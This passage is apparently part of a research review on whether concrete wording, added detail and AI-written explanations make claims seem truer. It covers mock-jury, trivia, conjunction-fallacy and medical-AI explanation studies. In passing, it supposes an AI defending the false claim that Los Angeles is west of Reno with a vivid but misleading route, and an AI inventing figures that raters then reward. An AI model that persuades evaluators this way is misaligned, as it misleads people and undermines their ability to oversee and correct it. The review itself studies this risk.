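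Each of the other four experiments used short explanations of twelve everyday events, and the two versions of an explanation differed in a single detail. In one story, Michael has a road accident after drinking eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics at Joe's bar. The concrete explanation lists the drinks, the abstract one attributes the accident to "an excessive amount of alcohol", and the irrelevant one lists the drinks and names the bar. The table gives the average ratings, with d calculated from the published test statistics.

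| Comparison | People | Concrete version | Other version | Stories in which concrete was ahead | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and abstract, cause easy to infer | 60 | 77.07 | 67.26 | 10 of 12 | 0.61 |
| Concrete and irrelevant, first set of stories | 61 | 76.23 | 69.65 | 10 of 12 | 0.40 |
| Concrete and irrelevant, second set of stories | 44 | 74.66 | 73.71 | 6 of 12 | 0.05 |
| Concrete and abstract, cause hidden | 36 | 68.18 | 82.50 | 1 of 12 | −0.53 |

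An irrelevant detail lowered ratings by almost seven points in the first set of stories but by only one in the second. In the landslide study, irrelevant facts had not lowered ratings. The researchers suspected this was because there were three such facts, or because people compared three explanations at once. The second set had one irrelevant fact per story and two explanations per screen, so neither reason can account for the small drop there.

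How much an irrelevant detail lowers an explanation's ratings may depend on the detail. In one story from the second set, a man had breathing problems caused by high levels of carbon dioxide, and the irrelevant detail was that he had breathed it at the school where he worked. Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that this detail helps readers picture what happened and understand other things about the case, such as why children were in danger. The seductive details that distract learners may likewise lower an explanation's ratings only a little.

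### When the detail hides the cause

In the last comparison in the table, the concrete version used a term that most people wouldn't understand. In the story about a warehouse fire, it gave the cause as "ethyl chloride", while the abstract version gave it as "a highly flammable material". In the story about breathing problems, the concrete version gave the carbon dioxide level as 3,000 parts per million, while the abstract version called it "very high". This time people rated the abstract explanations much higher, and their average rating was the highest of any version in the four experiments.

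The reversal helps explain the earlier results. Anyone who reads that Michael drank eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics can work out that he drank too much, so the list gives the cause as well as the details. "Ethyl chloride" gives only the details, unless the reader knows that it burns easily. People apparently prefer a more precise explanation only if they can still tell from it what the cause was. Strevens is right to that extent, but he would also shorten the list of drinks to "too much alcohol", and most participants preferred the list.

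In an example from the talk by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, the story about breathing problems had already mentioned "the very high level of 3000ppm". Participants could have supplied this cause themselves when an explanation left it out, but they still preferred the explanation that stated it. Bechlivanidis and colleagues also use the reversal as evidence against the idea that people like precision because it shows expertise, since "ethyl chloride" sounds more expert than "a highly flammable material" but participants rated it lower.

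Only 36 people took part in this experiment, and a chemist might have rated the warehouse explanations the other way round. Lay readers also differ. *Explanation Fiends and Foes*, a 2013 paper on how people understand products, distinguishes "fiends", who want a detailed account of how a product works, from "foes", who understand less from a detailed explanation than from a coarse one. Lim (2018) found in five studies that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. So even if raters prefer detail on average, a short general answer may score higher with some raters or on some questions.

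### The appeal of neuroscience

Psychologists already knew that irrelevant detail about the brain could raise an explanation's ratings. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to judge explanations of psychological findings, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know something overestimate how many others know it. The plain explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The other version added that brain scans showed the involvement of frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". Every thought involves some part of the brain, so naming the part doesn't help explain this mistake.

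Superfluous neuroscience raised ratings of psychological explanations among ordinary adults and neuroscience students, but not among experts. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also reported in 2015 that it made such explanations more appealing. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed that people generally favour explanations that refer to a lower-level science, one that deals with smaller parts of things. On this account, neuroscience impresses people because it lies a level below psychology, not because the brain has any special appeal.

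Bechlivanidis and colleagues propose that people simply like detail and precision, which lower-level explanations usually provide. The competing explanations in their experiments didn't differ in level. The fact that the plants on a hill are inedible is no more microscopic than the landslide, yet participants tolerated this irrelevant detail. This is good evidence that a liking for lower-level science can't be the only factor, but it doesn't rule out such a liking. The landslide study also showed only that irrelevant facts didn't lower ratings, whereas the neuroscience raised them.

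Technical detail may raise ratings when it is added to a plain explanation and lower them when it replaces one. This could explain why the neuroscience language raised ratings while "ethyl chloride" received low ones, even though frontal lobe circuitry is hardly more familiar to most people. The brain-scan version kept the plain psychological explanation and added technical language to it, whereas "ethyl chloride" replaced the words that named the cause. None of these experiments compared adding and replacing directly.

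### Explaining by principle and by story

Specific explanations often take the form of a story. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, compare two answers to the question "Why did you move to New Jersey?" One is that a recession had raised unemployment in Michigan while the speaker's industry was growing on the East Coast. The other is that the speaker ran into a friend at a bar, heard she had lost her job, began to worry, looked for work and found a good position in New Jersey.

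The first answer is abstractive: it explains the move by connecting it to a more general pattern. The second is experiential, because it follows the order and point of view of someone's experience. The answers therefore differ in structure as well as detail. Aronowitz and Lombrozo observe that mentioning the bar does not harm the second answer, but that adding that the speaker learned about the recession in a bar would weaken the first. This is their intuition, not an experimental result, but it may help explain why irrelevant facts harm some explanations more than others.

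Aronowitz and Lombrozo give two reasons why a story can improve understanding as well as entertain. The first is that it helps people simulate the event in their minds. Someone who hears that an acquaintance wore a bathing suit to a beach wedding and found the other guests in formal clothes knows at once that she felt embarrassed. They would find this harder to infer from the statement that a false belief led her to violate a social norm.

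The second reason is that a story can remain useful after the theory it first supported has been superseded. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described a patient, H.M., whose memory failed after brain damage, and attributed the failure to the hippocampus. Researchers later discovered that the damage extended beyond the hippocampus and that some of his problems came from the other damaged areas. The original generalisation is now mainly of historical interest, but scientists could reinterpret the observations of H.M. under newer theories because the report included details whose importance nobody could yet judge.

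These benefits have limits, as Aronowitz and Lombrozo acknowledge. Simulation can be shallow or biased, and a single case doesn't replace systematic evidence. A story can also lead a reader to simulate the wrong thing. Suppose an AI defends the false claim that Los Angeles is west of Reno by describing a drive west from Reno over the Sierra Nevada to San Francisco, then south along the coast to Los Angeles. The route is real and easy to imagine, but a reader who pictures the second leg as due south will miss that it goes farther east than the first leg went west.

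Stories can also lose detail when they are retold. In Aronowitz, Lewry and Lombrozo's *Experiential Explanations in Iterated Learning* (2020), people passed scientific explanations along a chain. Two studies, with 195 and 843 participants, found that stories and statements of principle survived about equally well when matched for quality. The stories became more abstract as they were passed on, while the statements of principle showed no such shift.

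### What a quality rating leaves out

Bechlivanidis and colleagues deliberately let participants decide what made an explanation good. The ratings therefore measure liking in a broad sense, which could include clarity, completeness or fidelity to the report. They can't measure whether participants could tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones, because the researchers presented the facts in every explanation as true, so participants never had to reject a landslide explanation for misstating the slope.

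Liking an explanation could still influence whether people believe it. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that people accept explanations partly because they feel they understand them, although this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be good. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once one knows it.

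In the landslide study, participants could see the slope of 37 degrees listed among the facts on the screen while they rated the explanations. An evaluator who reads the same figure in an AI's answer usually has no such list to check it against, and the AI may have invented the number.

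## Do concrete wording and added detail make a claim seem true?

Psychologists have measured belief separately from liking by giving people claims they can't check and asking how likely each is to be true. In some experiments, the researchers changed only the wording of a claim, and in others they added a trivial detail, an extra event or a photograph that gave people no good reason to believe it.

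### Concrete wording of the same fact

In 2010, Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people find a trivia statement more believable in concrete language than in abstract language, even when the content is the same. For example, the concrete version of one statement was "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson," and the abstract version was "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens." Both are false, because Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play.

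Hansen and Wänke based their wording on the linguistic category model, which sorts words by how much interpretation they need. "Punch" describes a single visible action, so it counts as concrete. "Hurt" is more abstract because it doesn't specify what happened, and state verbs and adjectives are more abstract still. The two sentences about Dickens are equally specific, but only the first describes an action that readers can picture.

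In the first experiment, 46 psychology students in Basel rated 52 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The effect size (d) was 0.48, about the same as that for the preference for exact figures in the landslide study.

Hansen and Wänke proposed two causes. Their second experiment suggested that concrete statements seem truer because they are more vivid, and the next two suggested that the wording also has to fit the reader's mindset. Concrete statements had an advantage especially when the researchers had primed participants to think concretely, or when the statements appeared in the foreground of a landscape photograph. Abstract statements seemed truer in the background than in the foreground.

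Other researchers relied on the finding in work on political persuasion and eyewitness testimony, but by 2018 nobody had independently repeated it. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the study with about ten times as many people. They registered their plan in advance and consulted Hansen, who checked the English translations of the statements. Participants marked any statement they already knew to be true or false, and the researchers excluded those ratings. One experiment used paper questionnaires in British and American classrooms, and the other ran online.

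| | Original | Replication in person | Replication online |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 46 | 246 | 220 |
| Effect size d | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Published 95% confidence interval | 0.19 to 0.78 | −0.03 to 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

Participants in both replications rated concrete statements about 0.03 of a point higher than abstract ones on the six-point scale. This is roughly a fifth of the original effect, and neither difference was statistically significant. The in-person results were 3.45 times more consistent with no effect than with an effect of the original size. For the online results, that ratio was less than two to one, which is weak evidence either way.

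There may still be a tiny effect, since both differences are in the same direction. Pooling them gives a rough estimate of about 0.09, which is borderline statistically significant. An effect that small would hardly change an evaluator's rating.

The researchers also found no clear support for the idea that wording must fit the reader's mindset. Hansen had suggested that statements about Switzerland might feel remote to British and American readers, which could weaken the effect of concrete wording. The researchers therefore wrote local replacements, such as a statement about surveillance cameras in London instead of one about bridges in Hamburg. Concrete wording had no clear advantage for either the local or the remote statements. They tested only geographical distance and did not repeat the experiments on vividness or priming.

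### Trivial details in eyewitness testimony

The replication tested how a fact is worded, but a specific explanation usually adds facts. In the late 1980s, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus studied added facts with mock jurors, who read a summary of an invented trial and judged the case.

*Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988) used two cases with conflicting eyewitnesses. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, the relative detail of the two sides' accounts affected how credible the witnesses seemed and how participants divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, the detail in the prosecution witness's account affected judgements of guilt. Some participants said that a witness who gave more detail must have a better memory of both the details and the offender.

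A further experiment in 1989 tested this reasoning. One eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit, and another, for the defence, said he was not. Both mentioned shop items that the culprit had dropped. The defence witness described them as "a few store items" in some versions and "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi" in others. The prosecution witness always said "a few store items", but in some versions a lawyer asked her what they were and she could not remember.

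Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* reports that when the prosecution witness could not remember the sweets and the drink, 47% of participants found the defendant guilty if the defence witness gave no details either. Only 6% did if she named the items. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about them, the defence witness's details had no statistically significant effect on judgements of guilt.

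The details seem to have mattered because they made the witness who gave them seem to have a better memory than the other. Participants also thought this witness remembered the culprit's face better. That inference may be mistaken, since in a 1981 experiment that Bell cites, people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than those who didn't.

A gap of 41 percentage points is surprisingly large for a detail as minor as two shopping items, and later studies had mixed results. Bell and a colleague found no significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty in four studies. Jones (1994), in *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses*, varied trivial detail separately from the witness's memory and confidence. Detail affected neither judgements of guilt nor ratings of the witness's accuracy, competence and consistency.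 Participants did respond when the witness had both a strong memory and high confidence. They may not have needed to infer how good her memory was from the details if they already knew.

Two other studies found that detail helped under certain conditions. In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors* (Heath, Grannemann and colleagues, 1997), 283 students read about a convenience-store robbery. Some witnesses mentioned typical purchases, some unusual ones, and some gave no details. Either kind of detail improved participants' view of a witness when the opposing witness gave none.

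The other study, *The impact of a statement* (1996), found that more detail generally gave a statement more influence on judgements of guilt when the speaker's honesty was not in question. When the speaker might have been lying, a moderate amount of detail had the most influence.

A rater comparing two AI answers is in a similar position to a juror hearing two witnesses. If one answer contains an invented figure and the other states that the figure is unknown, the rater may think the first model is better informed. None of these experiments tested that directly, though, and a witness's memory for a face is quite different from a model's knowledge of a subject.

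### An attorney's choice of words

A recent mock-jury experiment combined concrete wording with added content. In *Words Matter*, Healy, Miller and Yang (2025) asked 273 mock jurors to read the same summary of a case in which a woman blamed a chemical company for her cancer, followed by one of four closing statements from her attorney. The attorney described the company either positively or negatively, in either concrete or abstract language. For example, the cost of removing the chemicals was "millions of dollars" in the concrete negative version and "enormous" in the abstract negative version.

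Participants then rated how likely it was that the company had caused the cancer, from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Positive description of the company | Negative description of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract language | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Concrete language | 53.0 | 72.2 |

Concrete language did not make the attorney's case more convincing overall. Averaged across both tones of description, ratings were 62.6 for concrete language and 61.8 for abstract language. Negative descriptions raised the rating by 19 points when the language was concrete, but by only 5.5 points when it was abstract, a difference that was not statistically significant. Concrete language may therefore strengthen whatever a speaker is already suggesting, in either direction.

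The evidence for this is weak. The interaction between language and tone was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it was not significant for the final verdicts (p = 0.07). Participants also didn't rate the concrete and abstract statements as differing in abstraction, so they may not have noticed the intended difference.

More seriously, the concrete versions contained different allegations from the abstract ones. In the concrete negative statement, the attorney accused the company of destroying documents and of hiding or lying about its pollution tests. In the abstract one, she said only that the company was "not upfront" about the tests. Destroying documents is a worse offence, and a juror could reasonably hold it against the company however the attorney phrased it. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of the accusations may explain the result better than the wording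 does.

They also review earlier experiments that found the opposite. Mock jurors assigned more guilt in response to abstract descriptions of a person's character, such as "He is aggressive", than to descriptions of an act, such as "He shouted". An abstract description can be more damaging because it implies that the person often behaves that way.

### When a longer story seems likelier

Added details can make a claim seem more probable even when they make it less probable as a matter of logic. The conjunction rule in probability theory is

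P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either one is alone, because whenever both are true, each one is true. Adding statements to an explanation therefore can't make it more likely to be entirely true. If an explanation contains five independent statements and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Under the rule, a detail can still be evidence for an answer. Learning Reno's longitude should make someone more confident about which city is further west, but the answer and the longitude together can't be more probable than the answer alone.

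People often judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, participants read about Linda, who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

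Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people judge probability partly by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. They also noted that people can sometimes imagine or recall examples of a specific category more easily than examples of the broader category that contains it, so a detailed scenario may come to mind more readily than a vague one that covers more cases.

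Critics object that the participants may have been answering a different but sensible question. Someone who sees the two options side by side could take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not active in the feminist movement. On that reading, choosing the second option breaks no rule of probability. Some participants may also have understood "probable" in its everyday sense of "plausible".

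People commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they are told that 100 women fit Linda's description and asked how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman, who discovered this, thought that counting helps people see that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. Critics reply that "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable", and the finding is compatible with both explanations.

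An experiment with forecasters answers part of the objection. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, and gave higher estimates. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so the first group had no reason to read it as "suspension but no invasion". The forecasters may still have taken "probability" to mean something like plausibility, although they were professionals estimating numbers.

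Even the forecasters' judgements are partly defensible. Reading about an invasion gave the second group an idea of how relations might break down, which the first group may not have thought of. Each forecaster could then have made a reasonable estimate from what came to mind, and the first group's mistake would be more a failure of imagination than of logic. Tversky and Kahneman recognised this as one source of the fallacy.

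These disputes matter less for evaluators than for theories of human rationality. An evaluator who reads "likely to be correct" on a rating form as "makes sense" will still give a high score to a detailed but false explanation. And if details make a claim more believable by suggesting how it could be true, they can do the same for a wrong answer. For example, a reader who doubted the false claim that Los Angeles is west of Reno might accept it once an AI mentions that Los Angeles is on the coast.

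### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make a claim more believable even if it contains no evidence for it. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, use "truthiness" to mean a subjective feeling that something is true. They showed people the names of celebrities and asked some to judge quickly whether the claim that each person was alive was true, and others whether the claim that each person was dead was true. Some names appeared with a photo of the celebrity at work, such as a singer performing.

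Photos made people more likely to answer "true" both to the claim that an unfamiliar celebrity was alive and to the claim that the celebrity was dead. If the photos had only made the celebrities seem alive, people would have accepted the claim of death less often. Since one of the two claims about each celebrity had to be false, the photos also increased belief in false claims.

The effect also occurs with general knowledge. *The truthiness of visual evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013) describes a study in which people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches if they saw a picture of a bowl of macadamia nuts, even though the picture gave no evidence about the nuts' ancestry.

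Uninformative photos still influenced belief in claims up to two days later in *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), according to The Jury Expert. The study used claims such as that the Mona Lisa has no eyebrows, and showed half of them with a photo.

Verbal descriptions can raise belief in a claim as photos do, even when they have no bearing on it, according to a study by Newman and colleagues reported in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. The researchers speculated that photos and descriptions help people produce "pseudo evidence". For instance, someone judging the claim that an unfamiliar singer is dead might read a few facts about the singer, think of other singers from the same period, and remember that some have died. Processing fluency may also contribute, because related material makes a claim easier to take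 in.

The verbal descriptions are the part of these experiments most like an AI explanation that adds true but uninformative facts, such as that Los Angeles is on the Pacific.

In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, the same researchers found that related photos raised belief when people saw some claims with photos and some without, but made no difference when some people saw a photo with every claim and others saw none. As with ease of reading, the contrast between claims seems to matter more than the level, so irrelevant detail may affect a rater less if every answer contains some.

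Uninformative photos do not always make claims seem true. In an experiment reported in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information distorted people's memory, as usual, but adding such photos did not make them answer "true" more often.

### Which effects are firm?

The conjunction fallacy is the best supported of these effects. It appears both when people compare two statements directly and when separate groups each judge one, and critics mostly dispute why it happens. The effect of uninformative photos is also fairly well supported for quick judgements about unfamiliar facts, but much of the evidence comes from one network of researchers, and the effect depends on people seeing some claims with photos and others without.

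Whether trivial details influence jurors is much less certain. The most striking result appeared only when an opposing witness admitted that she couldn't remember, and several later studies found no effect. The evidence on attorneys' language is weaker still because the accusations changed along with the wording. Any effect on belief from replacing "is by" with "wrote" is probably too small to matter to a rater.

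A cause for a diplomatic crisis or a picture of an unfamiliar singer may have a firmer effect than a more concrete verb because it gives people material for constructing a reason to believe the claim, which the verb does not. If this is right, developers who worry about persuasive explanations should pay more attention to the facts a model adds than to how vividly it phrases them.

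## Does an AI explanation help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones?

Experiments with AI advice can show whether explanations help people spot wrong answers, because the researchers know which of the AI's answers are right. Experiments with trivia and eyewitnesses can show what makes a claim believable, but most don't show whether readers became better at spotting false ones. The most useful AI-advice experiments give some people the AI's answer alone and others the answer with an explanation.

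### The case for explanations

Advocates of AI explanations hope they will help users know when to trust an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that an explanation should identify the evidence for an output and disclose its uncertainty and limitations. On this view, an explanation is useful only if it helps doctors and patients decide whether to accept, question or disregard a recommendation.

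An explanation could help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones by exposing faulty reasoning. An evaluator who reads only the false claim that Los Angeles is west of Reno has no reasoning to check. If the AI adds that coastal cities lie west of inland ones, she can ask whether the coast runs straight north to south. The explanation may also teach her something she can use on the next question. If she rejects the answer, she can say which step was wrong, which is more useful to a colleague or a developer than a hunch that the answer is wrong.

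Similar hopes have influenced the law. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* interprets the Act as requiring medical AI to explain its reasoning. But it also describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation for wrong advice makes people trust a system when they shouldn't.

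An explanation should help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones if it exposes errors, but if it merely persuades, it should make them more likely to accept both.

### Medical students choosing a drug

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in China 15 exam questions each. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was right. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's explanation. GPT-4o chose the right drug for 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, while the students got 61.7% right in an earlier test without AI.

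In one question, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being right and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation listed his test results, compared them with recommended levels, and advised treating patients like him with a statin such as atorvastatin first. A student could easily confirm the test results from the question. But the results would have been the same whichever drug was right, so they don't count as checkable details here. The choice between the drugs depended on the general rule about statins, which was much harder to check.

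The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student's first choice wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, student's first choice right | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations raised evaluators' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 44% of the time, the same two effects would have lowered overall accuracy.

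The third row supports the idea that explanations can correct people's mistakes. The students in the last row had chosen the right drug before the AI recommended a wrong one, and they lost more confidence in the right drug when the AI explained its recommendation, which is evidence against the idea that explanations help people reject bad advice.

The harm was statistically significant only when the AI gave its advice as probabilities, as it did for the man with the heart attack. Explanations of wrong advice reduced accuracy from 18.2% to 11.6% in that format, and from 10.4% to 7.3% when the AI simply named one drug. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation can make people overlook the uncertainty in the probabilities. However, the students who saw probabilities were also more accurate without explanations, and the two falls are fairly similar in proportion.

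The students reported probabilities and didn't simply accept or reject the advice, so these figures don't give a d′. But Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate each student must have thought the AI was, given how far she changed her mind. If an AI is right with probability μ, and is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong drugs when it errs, then by Bayes' rule

odds on the AI's drug afterwards = odds before × 4μ / (1 − μ)

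When μ is 0.73, the advice should multiply the odds by about 11, so a student who had given the drug a 30% chance should raise that to about 82%. If she raises it further, she is overestimating the AI's accuracy.

Without explanations, students responded to right advice as if the AI were 83.9% accurate and to wrong advice as if it were 75.8% accurate. With explanations, the figures were 88.2% and 79.2%. Students gave right advice more weight, so they had some ability to tell it from wrong advice. But explanations increased the weight of both kinds by similar amounts, and the gap grew only from about eight points to nine. Explanations seem to have mainly made students more willing to accept advice, rather than better at judging whether it was right.

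Khanna and colleagues go further and argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations added more to the change in students' beliefs when the advice was wrong than when it was right. That conclusion is less secure, because when the AI was right, many students already favoured the same drug and had little room to move further towards it.

### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

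*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with other kinds. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures for that version.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They judged every photograph both with and without AI. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The other groups also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

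Without AI, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns are estimates that count agreement with the AI as acceptance and assume participants' unaided accuracy was the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

| | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Discrimination d′ | Criterion c |
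|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 1.03 | 0 |
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 0.92 | −0.35 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 0.93 | −0.40 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 0.92 | −0.50 |

Written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Evaluators' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was almost the same with all four kinds of help, but their tendency to accept answers increased further. People may have found the photographs that the AI got wrong harder or easier than the others, but the pattern is the same for any unaided accuracy between 55% and 80% on those photographs.

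The AI's prediction alone moved the criterion by 0.33, about twice as much as the further 0.17 from adding the written explanation. This extra readiness to accept was useful because the AI was right five times out of six. Written explanations improved overall accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. By the same figures, the prediction alone would have been better if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

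The written explanations rarely described features that weren't in the photograph. More often, they applied real medical criteria to ambiguous features. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Anyone could see some asymmetry in the photograph, so a quick check would have supported the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to the model may have made it sound more confident.

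Lay people also put more trust in written explanations than in heatmaps or similar images when the AI was right, especially if dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were "vague or generic". The preprint's quality ratings don't establish this. The dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was, so a very specific explanation could have scored badly because its details were false.

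### Were the doctors harder to mislead?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. Wrong advice from the AI barely changed their accuracy, and press coverage described them as resistant to its mistakes.

However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been no less accurate, so steady accuracy doesn't show that the physicians rejected the bad advice.

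On the same task, 320 medical students were more likely than the physicians to be right when the AI was right and wrong when it was wrong, a pattern Xu and colleagues call deference. This suggests that experience offers some protection against deference, although the measure also counts people who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the difficult cases themselves.

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu explains the difference by saying that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This fits the research on reading, in which people could notice a false statement only if they knew something about the subject.

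Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the explanations may have helped physicians judge when they were likely to be wrong, which would help them decide when to ask for a second opinion. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

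The protection also seemed weaker when physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

An AI can also reach the right answer and give a bad explanation for it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested what people learn from such explanations. They asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone and another saw GPT-4o's answers. The other two also saw explanations, which fitted the style the AI had named in one group and didn't in the other. The researchers studied only cases where the AI's answer was right.

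Participants classified 12 buildings with whatever help their group received, then six more without help. Finally, they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy.

| | No AI | Answer only | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy during the main task | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, without help | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
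| Score for descriptions of the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

People who saw explanations that didn't fit the answers still classified 86% of the buildings correctly. For most decisions, they accepted the correct answer despite the wrong explanation, even though they could click a button to read about the styles. They did somewhat worse than people who saw correct explanations, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong.

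The wrong explanations seem to have harmed what people learned about the styles. People who saw them described the styles less well than people who saw only the AI's answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also did slightly worse than people who had no AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The effect on later performance is less certain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. But in the final test, people who had seen wrong explanations did about as well as those who had seen only answers. They did worse than people who had seen correct explanations, but this difference was not significant after correction either (p = 0.085). Participants may have learned to recognise a style from the AI's correct labels while learning the wrong reasons for it.

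This experiment can't show whether explanations help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones, because it included no wrong answers. It does show that evaluators who score only the final answer would give full marks to an explanation that teaches its readers something false.

### Screening proposals for innovation

In medicine and architecture, the AI's answer influenced people more than its explanation did. An experiment on innovation proposals found a similar result, but the explanations also changed which mistakes people made.

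*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, describes an experiment by researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. They asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation challenge. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written reason for it. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts.

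Evaluators who did not see the AI's recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time. Agreement rose to roughly 75% when evaluators saw the recommendations, and adding explanations barely changed it.

But the AI's recommendations brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts' only when the AI gave no reasons. When it gave reasons for rejecting an entry, evaluators became more likely to reject that entry. They passed fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed.

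The researchers connect this result to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting an unproven idea may also feel safer than backing it, and a written reason gives the evaluator a justification. If so, an explanation that criticises an AI's answer could make raters too strict, just as one that defends the answer can make them too lenient.

Okoone gives no rates for the two kinds of error, so it isn't possible to calculate how well evaluators told good entries from bad ones. One kind of error fell and the other rose, which suggests that evaluators became more likely to reject entries. The improvement seen with bare recommendations disappeared when reasons were added, which suggests that the reasons may also have made evaluators worse at telling the entries apart. The experts' opinions are an imperfect standard too, since nobody yet knows which ideas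 would have succeeded.

### Studies in which explanations helped

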